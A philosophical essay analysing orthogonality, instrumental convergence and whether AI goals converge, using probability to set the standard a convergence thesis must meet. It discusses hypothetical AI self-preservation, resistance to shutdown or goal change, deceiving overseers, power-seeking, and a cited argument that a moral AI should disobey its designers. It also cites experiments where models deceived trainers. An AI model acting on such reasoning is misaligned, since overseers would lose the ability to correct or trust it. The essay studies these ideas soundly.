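# How strong a convergence thesis would need to be to defeat AI catastrophe arguments

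## The catastrophe argument and the claim that would block it

According to AI catastrophe arguments, advanced artificial intelligence could do enormous and lasting harm because a very capable system might pursue goals that are bad for people. In the most severe version, which the literature calls existential risk, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk, as Müller and Cannon (2021) use the term in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also includes very large damage that humanity survives.

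A common reply to the catastrophe argument is that a mind intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to want something sensible. On this view, capable minds tend toward the same goals, or toward the right ones, so we need not worry about bad goals. How strong this claim must be to defeat the argument depends on what the argument assumes.

### Goals, intelligence and paperclips

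The argument is about agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world, holds beliefs about that world and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.

The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only final goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The machine resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A big mistake by well-meaning programmers in designing the goal system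 would be enough to cause this, without any hatred of people.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A machine that excels at working out which factories to build, and how to stop anyone from closing them, is intelligent in this sense even if all it wants is to make paperclips. This is part of the answer to the common objection that nothing so intelligent would want something so silly. Some philosophers use "rationality" in a richer sense that includes sensitivity to what there is objective reason to want, and the paperclip maximizer may well be irrational by that standard. Bostrom prefers the narrower notion because it is the one that matters for predicting what a system will do, and a system can fall short of the richer standard and still be very powerful.

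Using this definition, Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." This means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point describes a possible agent. The phrase "more or less" allows for some odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

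The thesis is about what is possible. It allows for a benevolent superintelligence, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a machine whatever goal one likes is easy in practice. He also holds that an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and he made it before anyone had trained large language models on human writing.

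### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why even a goal that sounds harmless, such as making paperclips, might lead to harm. It holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are preserving oneself, protecting one's final goals from change, improving one's cognition, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

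The paperclip maximizer has a reason to want all of these. If someone switches it off, it makes no more paperclips. If someone rewrites its goal, its future self will make something else, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. This reason for an agent to keep its final goals from changing is called goal preservation. Smarter planning and better machinery would let it make more paperclips from each tonne of metal, and more metal would let it make more still. People might interfere, and their bodies and cities are made of matter it could use. The reasoning barely changes if the machine has some other open-ended goal.

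Much of the later literature groups these instrumental goals together as power, and philosophers disagree about how far the thesis extends. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will actually pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an agent usually has several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest for one. The catastrophe argument needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines a leading informal defense of that claim and a leading mathematical one, and finds that neither establishes it.

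Tarsney is more sympathetic. To model ignorance about what future systems will want, Tarsney considers agents with randomly generated final goals and asks which of two positions they would choose. On several definitions of power, such agents are more likely to choose the more powerful position. But Tarsney also proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict the choice. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few terrible ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about its few favorites, and there is no neutral way to rank these two kinds of power. The thesis predicts most when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

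Thorstad's objection is strongest when applied to systems that also have goals concerning people, fairness, or the law, and weakest when applied to something like the paperclip maximizer, which by definition has no second goal to restrain it. So even the dispute over instrumental goals depends partly on what final goals capable systems will have.

### The argument in two premises

Müller and Cannon give the standard argument for existential risk in a very short form:

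1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon themselves think the argument fails because its two premises need different senses of "intelligence". Häggström (2021) rejects this charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, but accepts that the short form of the argument captures an important part of how researchers in the field reason.

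Read literally, though, the second premise fits the conclusion poorly. In one respect it is stronger than necessary. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that the worry requires only that a superintelligence could have morally bad goals. Even if many final goals were impossible for a superintelligence, the danger would remain as long as some bad ones were possible.

In another respect, the premise is too weak, because "can" covers remote possibilities. Suppose a superintelligence would very likely, though not necessarily, have morally appropriate goals. As Dung points out, this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis but would undermine the argument for existential risk. A paperclip maximizer that is possible in principle is not much of a threat if nobody is at all likely to build it. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about which minds are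 possible and still reject the conclusion about those that will actually exist.

### The argument as a claim about probability

The argument is better stated in terms of probability. Häggström remarks that its conclusion was always probabilistic, since a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. Häggström estimated the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, so "nonzero" here does not mean "tiny".

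The premise about superintelligence can also be weaker. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, though they might be worse than people at many other things. These systems make and carry out plans using models of the world that are accurate enough to capture what gaining power over people would achieve. The premise then requires only dangerous capability, meaning enough ability to cause a catastrophe if the system's goals are bad.

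The argument is now that there is a real chance a system with dangerous capability will have goals whose pursuit is disastrous for people.

Carlsmith reaches a conclusion of this kind in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build such systems; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put a rough probability on each step and arrived at about 5 percent overall in April 2021, an estimate he called highly unstable, then raised the figure to more than 10 percent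 in May 2022. The breakdown is more useful than the overall number because it shows which step's probability a given objection would have to lower.

For an objection about goals, a coarser breakdown will do:

P(catastrophe) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(C | B and D)

Here D means that people build a system with dangerous capability, B that the system has goals whose pursuit is disastrous for people, and C that nobody stops it in time. The vertical bar means "given that". The middle term is the chance of bad goals. The orthogonality thesis implies little more than that this chance can be above zero. If instrumental convergence holds in a strong form, it raises the chance, because more final goals then count as disastrous. The paperclip goal, for example, counts as disastrous only because a capable paperclip maker would seek everyone's resources.

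Neither thesis establishes how large the chance is. That depends on how real systems acquire their goals, and Tarsney says explicitly that a proof about randomly generated goals gives no reason to think that the goals of actual AI systems will be random or close to it. They might be predictably benign. But the chance does not have to be high for the argument to matter. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

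### The convergence thesis

A convergence thesis is an objection to the middle term of the catastrophe argument, the chance that AI systems have bad goals. In its general form, it is the claim that sufficiently capable AI systems come to share one of a small set of final goals. If all of those goals are good for people, the chance of bad goals shrinks and, in the limit, disappears.

The convergence thesis is easy to confuse with instrumental convergence, which supports the catastrophe argument. Instrumental convergence concerns the means agents use and allows their final goals to differ without limit, whereas the convergence thesis opposes the catastrophe argument by claiming that the final goals themselves converge. The two ideas are also in some tension, because if capable agents protect whatever final goals they already have, a machine whose original goal is to make paperclips has a reason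 to resist converging on anything else.

Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's final goal as a point that may move as the system reflects and revises what it wants. The disagreement is then about where such points can come to rest. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can come to rest almost anywhere. On the most ambitious convergence thesis, they all end up in the same place. There could also be a handful of resting places, in which case a system's starting point would determine where it ended up, and designers would have to choose that starting point well.

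The best-known argument for convergence on a single endpoint uses three ideas from moral philosophy. Moral realism, as used here, is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, although some realists do not insist on this independence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Moral knowledge is knowledge of those truths, and a realist still has to explain how anyone could acquire it. Motivational internalism, in the simple form found in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, is the view that anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalism denies this.

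Häggström calls the combination of moral realism, knowable moral truth and internalism that would make a superintelligence act morally the Moral Realism Tall Order. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent might reason flawlessly about means and ends but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts.

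Versions of the convergence thesis still appear regularly, and they differ a good deal in strength. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses the term *natural alignment* for the prospect that AI systems will come to share human values without anyone forcing them to, either by discovering objective moral truths or by adopting values that evolved in humans. The paper gives this at most "a decent chance" if moral truths are real. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) more confidently dismisses the paperclip scenario as "highly unrealistic", arguing that evolved intelligence is laden with values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

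Even if both claims are right, the first gives only a decent chance of agreement, so it lowers the chance of bad goals but leaves it well above zero. The second might rule out paperclips as a goal, but it does not settle which values an intelligent machine would have, and what one creature needs to flourish may be very bad for its neighbors.

A convergence thesis could weaken the catastrophe argument without making its conclusion false. Halving the chance of bad goals, with everything else fixed, halves the risk, but half of a serious risk can still be serious. To defeat the argument outright, convergence would have to apply, with few or no exceptions, to the systems people actually build, take effect before those systems have dangerous capabilities, and lead to values that are good for humans.

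## How much has to be shown, and by whom

A critic can refute the orthogonality thesis without refuting the risk argument. In his article *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky interprets the thesis as the claim that for every goal a mind could feasibly pursue, there is at least one possible intelligent agent that pursues it. The risk argument is about the comparatively few systems that people will build and that will be capable of great harm. To refute it, a critic would have to show that almost all of these systems will have goals people can live with.

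### Incompleteness and Convergence

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* describes weaker and stronger ways to deny orthogonality. The weaker claim, Incompleteness, is that "there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have". The stronger claim, Convergence, is that "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals". A set counts as small if it is smaller than the range of goals humans have today. Such a set could still be varied, since the human motivations Armstrong describes include those of both religious saints and serial killers.

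Showing that a superintelligence could not have certain final goals is enough to refute orthogonality, even the restricted version that Armstrong defends, which leaves out odd cases such as a mind that wants to be stupid. Suppose someone proved that no superintelligence could have the manufacture of physical objects as its final goal. Orthogonality would be false, and a paperclip maximizer would be impossible. But a superintelligence could still want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it would have the same reason to turn the Earth into computers as a paperclip maximizer would have to turn it into paperclips.

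Incompleteness could even make matters worse, because the impossible goals might be the good ones. According to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only certain goals stay stable when a powerful system reflects on itself, and that goals friendly to humans may not be among them.

Convergence also leaves open which goals AIs end up with, though it sounds more reassuring. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a thesis opposed to orthogonality is that every AI, however it is built, will end up caring only about its own survival. If that were true, orthogonality would be false and the outlook would still be terrible.

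### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong's case against Convergence starts with the builders. Suppose a builder wants a superintelligence to have some goal G, but suspects that superintelligences tend to drift toward a different goal. The builder then has strong reason to prevent the drift. A builder with immoral aims, for example, would program the machine to ignore morality. For Convergence to hold, such attempts must fail for the vast majority of goals. Armstrong also asks why failure should narrow the range of goals, when bugs and accidents might be expected to widen it.

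Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies orthogonality must accept seven things:

1. For some goals, a builder who has the goal and is able to build a superintelligence cannot build one that shares it, even though such a superintelligence could exist.
2. Such a goal cannot arise by accident either, and mistakes do little to widen the range of possible goals.
3. Nobody can build an oracle, meaning a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, or redirect a superintelligence's planning skills to another purpose.
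4. A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. Programmers can write an algorithm that acts in a certain way when it will keep running afterwards, but not one that acts in the same way when someone will then switch it off.
6. Every AI comes to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
7. No other trick for constraining a superintelligence's goals would work.

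The claim about oracles rests on the possibility of connecting an oracle to a much more modest AI with goal G. The modest AI would use the oracle to predict the result of each available action, then take whichever was best for G. Together they would behave like a superintelligence with goal G, so a denier has to say that nobody can build the oracle. Similarly, a committee of human-level AIs pursuing G could oversee everything a superintelligence does, although Armstrong concedes that a vastly superhuman system might fool any committee.

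The point about switching off involves a kind AI that agrees to pursue G for one day in return for something it values. Its owners switch it off that evening, before they have to give it what they promised, and start a fresh copy the next morning. The sixth point rules out an AI that cares only about a fictional world, such as a game. People who controlled the game could offer it favors there in exchange for help with G outside the game.

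The oracle argument is the most persuasive, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions, and it is hard to see why it would lose that skill if its goal changed. Armstrong admits that the last two constructions might not work, depending on the details. But all of these arguments are about what someone could build.

### Possible, probable and certain

Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that only people who think convergence is necessary need to defend Armstrong's list. Cooper argues that all seven items could be false even if the goals of superintelligences converge strongly in practice. Similarly, we can be confident that the next airliner will have doors even though a manufacturer could build one without them.

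Cooper also notes that some of the constructions don't show bad goals. A superintelligence might be entirely benevolent even if people could trick it into giving advice that they then used for malicious purposes. The benevolent AI hired by the day is an example, since the danger comes from its owners and not from its final goals.

Cooper's wider complaint is that people conflate three claims. The weakest is that almost any goal could be combined with high intelligence. A stronger claim is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so a friendly AI would be extraordinarily lucky. Arguments for the weakest claim barely support the others. Armstrong is fairly careful, writing that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals, and he expects real training methods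 to aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. But he describes his conclusion as "extremely little constraint" on goals, and Cooper thinks a reader could easily take this to mean that all goals are about equally likely.

Cooper classifies claims about intelligence and goals by the kind of relationship they propose, how likely it is to hold, and what behavior it leads to. Goals might vary systematically with intelligence (correlation), become more predictable as intelligence rises (convergence), or do neither (independence). The relationship might be merely possible, practically guaranteed, or somewhere in between, in which case evidence is needed to determine how likely it is. It might lead to behavior that is friendly to humans, behavior that is morally best whether or not humans benefit, or something else entirely.

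On this scheme, Armstrong attacks the claim that goals are guaranteed to converge, which doesn't specify the goals they converge on. Almost any kind of relationship between intelligence and goals would defeat the risk argument if it were very probable and led to goals friendly to humans. A claim that such a relationship exists is weaker than Armstrong's target in one respect, because it allows exceptions in principle, but more demanding in another, because it has to specify the resulting goals.

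Cooper describes several ways this could come about. Perhaps the most important, in Cooper's view, is that building an AI with goals compatible with ours may turn out to be about as easy as building any other kind, and nearly all developers will want to do it. This is plausible, but it depends on developers trying to build such an AI, so it gives them no reason to stop trying.

### The standard

Once the question is about probability, the standard that a convergence thesis has to meet can be written down:

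P(at least one system has disastrous goals | people build systems with dangerous capability) < ε

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number. How small it must be depends on the other terms in the breakdown of catastrophe, which are the chance that people build such systems and the chance that nobody stops a bad one in time. Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 50 percent and the second is 20 percent. To keep the overall chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent, ε can be no higher than 1 percent, because 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.001.

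Four conditions follow from the inequality:

- **Scope.** The inequality is about systems that people build, so a proof about ideally rational agents helps only if real systems resemble them closely enough.
- **Reliability.** The probability has to be below ε, so a strong tendency toward good goals may not be enough if it has occasional exceptions.
- **Timing.** The inequality applies as soon as a system has dangerous capability. If goals improve only at some much higher level of intelligence, the improvement may come too late.
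- **Friendliness.** A goal is disastrous because of what its pursuit does to people. Agreement among machines is no help unless they agree on something good for humans.

A thesis can do very well on three of these conditions and still fail. If every superintelligence came to love humanity, but only after ten years of reflection, one could still cause a catastrophe before then. Convergence that falls short on one condition can still be useful if something else, such as careful training or good security, makes up the difference. It would then be one of several reasons to think the risk is low, but would not defeat the argument by itself.

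### Twenty systems

Reliability is harder to achieve than it may seem, because people are unlikely to build just one dangerous system. If there are n systems and each independently has a probability p of having disastrous goals, then

P(at least one bad system) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there are 20 systems and convergence works 99 percent of the time, so p is 1 percent. The chance that all 20 turn out well is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance of at least one failure. Bringing that below 1 percent would require a failure rate of about 0.05 percent per system, or one in 2,000. With 100 systems at the original 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

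Adding up risk this way also causes trouble for regulators. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, considers the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should, very roughly, avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. The principle does not specify whether it applies to each decision separately or to many together. If the threshold were 5 percent, it would permit each of the 20 systems, at 1 percent apiece, but forbid the whole set, at 18 percent. Each developer could truthfully report that its system was within the limit.

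The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Developers use similar methods and overlapping data, and they copy what works, so a flaw in one system's goals may well appear in the others. The table keeps each system's chance of failure at about 1 percent and changes only how much of that chance comes from a single flaw shared by every system.

| Source of failures | At least one of 20 fails | Two or more fail | All 20 fail |
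|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws only | 18% | 1.7% | practically 0% |
| Half separate, half shared | 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| One shared flaw only | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Shared flaws lower the chance that at least one system is bad and raise the chance that all of them are. The average number of bad systems is about 0.2 in every row.

The calculation also assumes that a single bad system is enough for disaster, but good systems might be able to contain it. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, discusses futures in which many superhuman systems coexist. *The polarity problem* compares a single superintelligence that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning that it has goals people would want it to have, with a large population of superintelligences of which 10 percent are aligned. It argues that the large population is safer, because humanity would be sure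 to have some powerful advocates.

In a reply to Dung, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a simple version of this idea in which the systems bargain with one another. If the aligned systems end up with a share of resources proportional to their numbers, humanity survives on that share, and a cautious person would prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of getting everything. They add that this may not happen, because the systems might fight instead of bargaining, destroying humanity might be easy even with defenders present, or making systems safe might leave them less capable than the others.

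Containment can make the standard much easier to meet. If 19 good systems could always stop one bad one, but 18 could never stop two, the middle column of the table would apply, and the chance of disaster with separate flaws would fall from 18 percent to 1.7 percent. If the only failures came from a shared flaw, containment would not help, because there would be no good systems left to stop the bad ones. So a defender of convergence may be able to tolerate a failure rate higher than one in 2,000, but needs to know something about how failures are related and whether the good systems could stop the bad ones.

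### Who has to prove what

So far the burden of proof has fallen on the defender of convergence. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that people who dismiss the risk should have to explain how humanity will survive. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then consider four "survival stories" in which one of the premises fails. Scientific barriers might stop progress, humanity might ban the research, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Convergence is a version of the story about goals. They argue that because each story faces serious difficulties, ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence.

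But the estimate depends on whether one starts from ways to survive or from steps to disaster. Dung observes that a list of ways to survive may be incomplete, in which case the method overestimates the risk. A list of steps to disaster, such as Carlsmith's, can lead to an underestimate by leaving out other routes. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound, though they doubt that it is far too high.

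People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe also have a burden of proof. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that nation-states have conflicting goals and favor their own citizens, yet nobody would infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would also want to know how it could happen, for example through nuclear weapons and the kind of people in charge of them. Svarc thinks the risk argument needs to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is a system's best way to achieve its goals, all things considered, even if that means destroying humanity. This is a much stronger claim than that AI systems would find power useful, which is not enough for the argument.

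This is close to what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that claim unproven. Many people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Someone who expects AI systems to be different has to explain why.

One explanation is that training will give the systems goals that nobody intended. Thorstad agrees that this will often happen to some degree, but a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but no threat to anyone. The argument requires systems that care far too little about whether they disempower humanity, or that value something else so highly that it outweighs everything people would lose. Thorstad thinks no known failure comes close to this. One of his examples is a game-playing agent that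 learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Cappelen and colleagues answer this kind of doubt with newer experiments in which leading language models deceived their trainers or tried to avoid shutdown.

Another explanation, which Thorstad examines, rests on a 2021 theorem by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter various rooms or shut down for good. The theorem covers every way of shuffling the values that the agent might place on the possible outcomes. Under most of these shuffles, the agent does better by keeping more options open. Shutdown leads to only one outcome, forever, so comparatively few shuffles make it the best choice. This seems to suggest that most agents would resist being switched off.

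Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave them. By the theorem's way of counting, Dreamland offers the most options, so most agents should choose it. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If they would not, because a clever agent sees little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, then the number of options is a poor guide to what the agent wants.

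The underlying problem is that people are unlikely to build the agents that result from shuffling an agent's values. Thorstad, for example, would help an old lady across the street. Most shuffles of his values would favor a crime instead, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But it does not follow that he is decent only by luck, since his upbringing and capacity to learn are part of the reason.

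Thorstad is right that these arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. But that claim is about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do, and someone who believes only that there is a serious risk can rely on a weaker one. Each of the 20 systems above was 99 percent likely to be harmless, but there was still an 18 percent chance that at least one would not be. In their replies, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they never set out to prove that alignment will fail, only that the chance of failure is too large to ignore. They still need to give a reason for thinking the chance is that large, and the lack of proof that the systems are safe is not such a reason.

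If neither side has proved its case, the probability of disastrous goals depends on evidence about how real systems acquire their goals, and does not default to zero, one or one half. What someone has to show depends on their conclusion. Arguing that catastrophe is likely takes a claim nearly as strong as the one Thorstad describes, while arguing that the risk is negligible because goals converge requires all four conditions to hold. The position between them, that the risk is uncertain but serious, requires only some positive reason to put the chance above ε. This is easier to defend because the high stakes make ε small. If the worst a bad system could do were to lose its owner some money, a convergence thesis with occasional exceptions would be strong enough.

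## Convergence through moral truth

A convergence thesis that allows almost no exceptions needs stronger support than a trend. One traditional argument for it treats a bad goal as a kind of mistake. If killing people to make paperclips is a mistake, then a system that is good enough at finding mistakes should find that one. The argument assumes that there are moral truths, that a very intelligent system would learn them, and that knowing them would move it to act on them.

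### The morality explosion

The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. David Hume disagreed, holding that a being could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, connects their dispute to an intelligence explosion, in which machines design machines more intelligent than themselves, which then do the same. If Kant is right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, later machines should have better values than earlier ones. This "morality explosion" would presumably end in benign machines.

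A drawback is that a machine that can reject its predecessors' values as irrational can also reject the values we gave it, so people would have less say over what later machines want. *Against Coercion* endorses this consequence. It argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values regardless of what its designers want, and will have a duty to disobey demands that contradict those values.

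Chalmers leans toward Hume but is not certain, and he mentions several ways the Kantian argument could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, so a machine could plan brilliantly without having it. Intelligence might also affect values without improving them. Chalmers also warns against assuming that every AI will have a Humean design, in which goals are separate from reasoning about facts and means. Such designs are certainly possible, at least for limited systems, but it is less obvious that human minds work this way or that this is an effective way to build AI.

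### The Tall Order, part by part

Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order combines moral realism, knowable moral truth and internalism. A hypothetical superintelligent machine illustrates what each part contributes. Its only final goal is to win at the board game Go, and it has worked out that killing everyone would improve its chances.

If moral realism is false, a superintelligence cannot discover that killing is objectively wrong. It could presumably still learn, to use Häggström's examples, that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. But a machine that cares about Go would probably not care about either fact.

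If moral truths exist but intelligence is not enough to discover them, killing everyone may be wrong without a machine ever finding out. The machine could also arrive at a false moral view. Internalism would then make matters worse, because it ties motivation to what an agent judges to be right, whether or not the judgement is true. A machine that sincerely concluded it ought to do something terrible would be motivated to do it.

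We can also too easily assume that a superintelligence would agree with us about ethics. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers observes that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan imagines superintelligences holding the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan himself finds most appealing. Chalmers jokes that, by the same reasoning, they will certainly share his own dualism about the mind. He thinks they would more likely have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated.

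Without internalism, a machine might understand thoroughly that killing is wrong and still kill. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out that moral intention does not require moral motivation. A person can intend to keep a promise out of duty while having little desire to, and an AI could intend to act morally without the feelings or desires that go with moral motivation. This is a fair point about what a moral machine could be like. But a machine that firmly intends to do what is right already has the goal that convergence was supposed to give it, and the paper's point doesn't explain why an intelligent machine would form that intention rather than another.

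Even with all three parts in place, the motivation has to be strong enough. The simple form of internalism promises only some motivation, whereas Häggström's version compels any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the moral truth to act on it. Suppose the extra wins from killing everyone are worth G to the Go machine, and its moral motivation not to kill has strength m on the same scale. It refrains only if

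m > G

Simple internalism guarantees that m is greater than zero. The Tall Order requires m to exceed G for every goal a machine might start with, in every situation where acting immorally would serve that goal.

### Müller and Cannon's Go player

Critics of the risk argument can make a similar case without mentioning moral realism. Müller and Cannon, for example, argue that its two premises need different senses of "intelligence". The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human cognitive abilities at a far higher level. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's sense of the word. Each premise is plausible in its own sense, but the conclusion doesn't follow when the senses differ.

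One attempt to repair the argument uses the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful, because people with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Go programs already play far better than any human and are no threat to anyone, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to reason about things outside the game, such as its power supply and its opponent's weaknesses. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo that can do this. In the usual account of the risk, it can work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent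 to lose, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that superior play is more honorable than bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can take such a wide view of its situation would not also consider its own goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide to lose after realizing that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

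They accept that highly capable machines with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use them badly. So even if their argument is right, it offers reassurance only about machines with the full range of human abilities, including whatever ability lets people see that a goal is not worth having. A machine could be dangerously capable without that ability.

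### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon list four things that a defender of the risk argument might say about a superintelligence and its goals, and reject them all because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considers each in turn:

1. **It cannot reflect on its goals.** This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, since humans can do it.
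2. **It can reflect on them but does not.** A superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good means is a large part of intelligence. How often it would reflect on its final goals is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
3. **It reflects on its final goals but never revises them.** This is nearly right, with some unusual exceptions.
4. **It revises its goals but does not act on the new ones.** This makes no sense if a machine's goals are, by definition, what it acts to achieve.

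The reply therefore depends on the third case. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips, and reflecting by that standard should nearly always lead it to keep the goal it has.

Häggström also answers the charge that some thoughts are mysteriously unavailable to the Go player, by distinguishing two kinds of access. A proposition is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. Everything people can think about is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false proposition less strongly accessible. For example, a superintelligence is less likely than we are to conclude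 that the moon is made of green cheese.

The proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go and the number of wins stays the same. The machine fully understands the proposition and rejects it because it is intelligent. On this account, people change their goals more readily than the machine does partly because they are confused about what they want.

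One answer to the charge of ambiguity is that all of the machine's reasoning, including its reasoning about people and power supplies, serves its goal, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. But this answer assumes that "negative utility" has no objective meaning that would matter to the machine, which a moral realist would dispute.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer could not recognize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This reply works only if a machine can have making paperclips as a stable final goal, and if the Tall Order is true, no sufficiently intelligent machine can. Häggström admits that his reply therefore has "a bit of circularity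 to it".

The exchange ends roughly in a draw. Müller and Cannon need the Tall Order, or something close to it, to explain why the Go player would care about what it discovers, but they don't argue for it. Häggström needs it to be false and doubts it, but doesn't show that it is false. Either side would be assuming what it needs to prove if it claimed to have settled what a superintelligence would want, though only someone who claims that there is no risk needs to have settled this.

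### Would moral truth overcome goal preservation?

In Häggström's third case, the machine keeps its goal because of goal preservation. If V₀ is the value it currently gives to outcomes, it accepts a change of final goal only if

expected V₀ after changing > expected V₀ after keeping

An AI's current goal can give it a reason to adopt a different one. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and tells it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in sight. If it agrees, its captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The machine changes its goal at once, because doing so will result in more paperclips.

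Bostrom describes four other cases in which an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. It might change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. It might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a compassionate agent. Or storing part of its goal might take more resources than that part is worth. Only an agent that already wants better goals would adopt them because they are better, and someone must have given it that desire.

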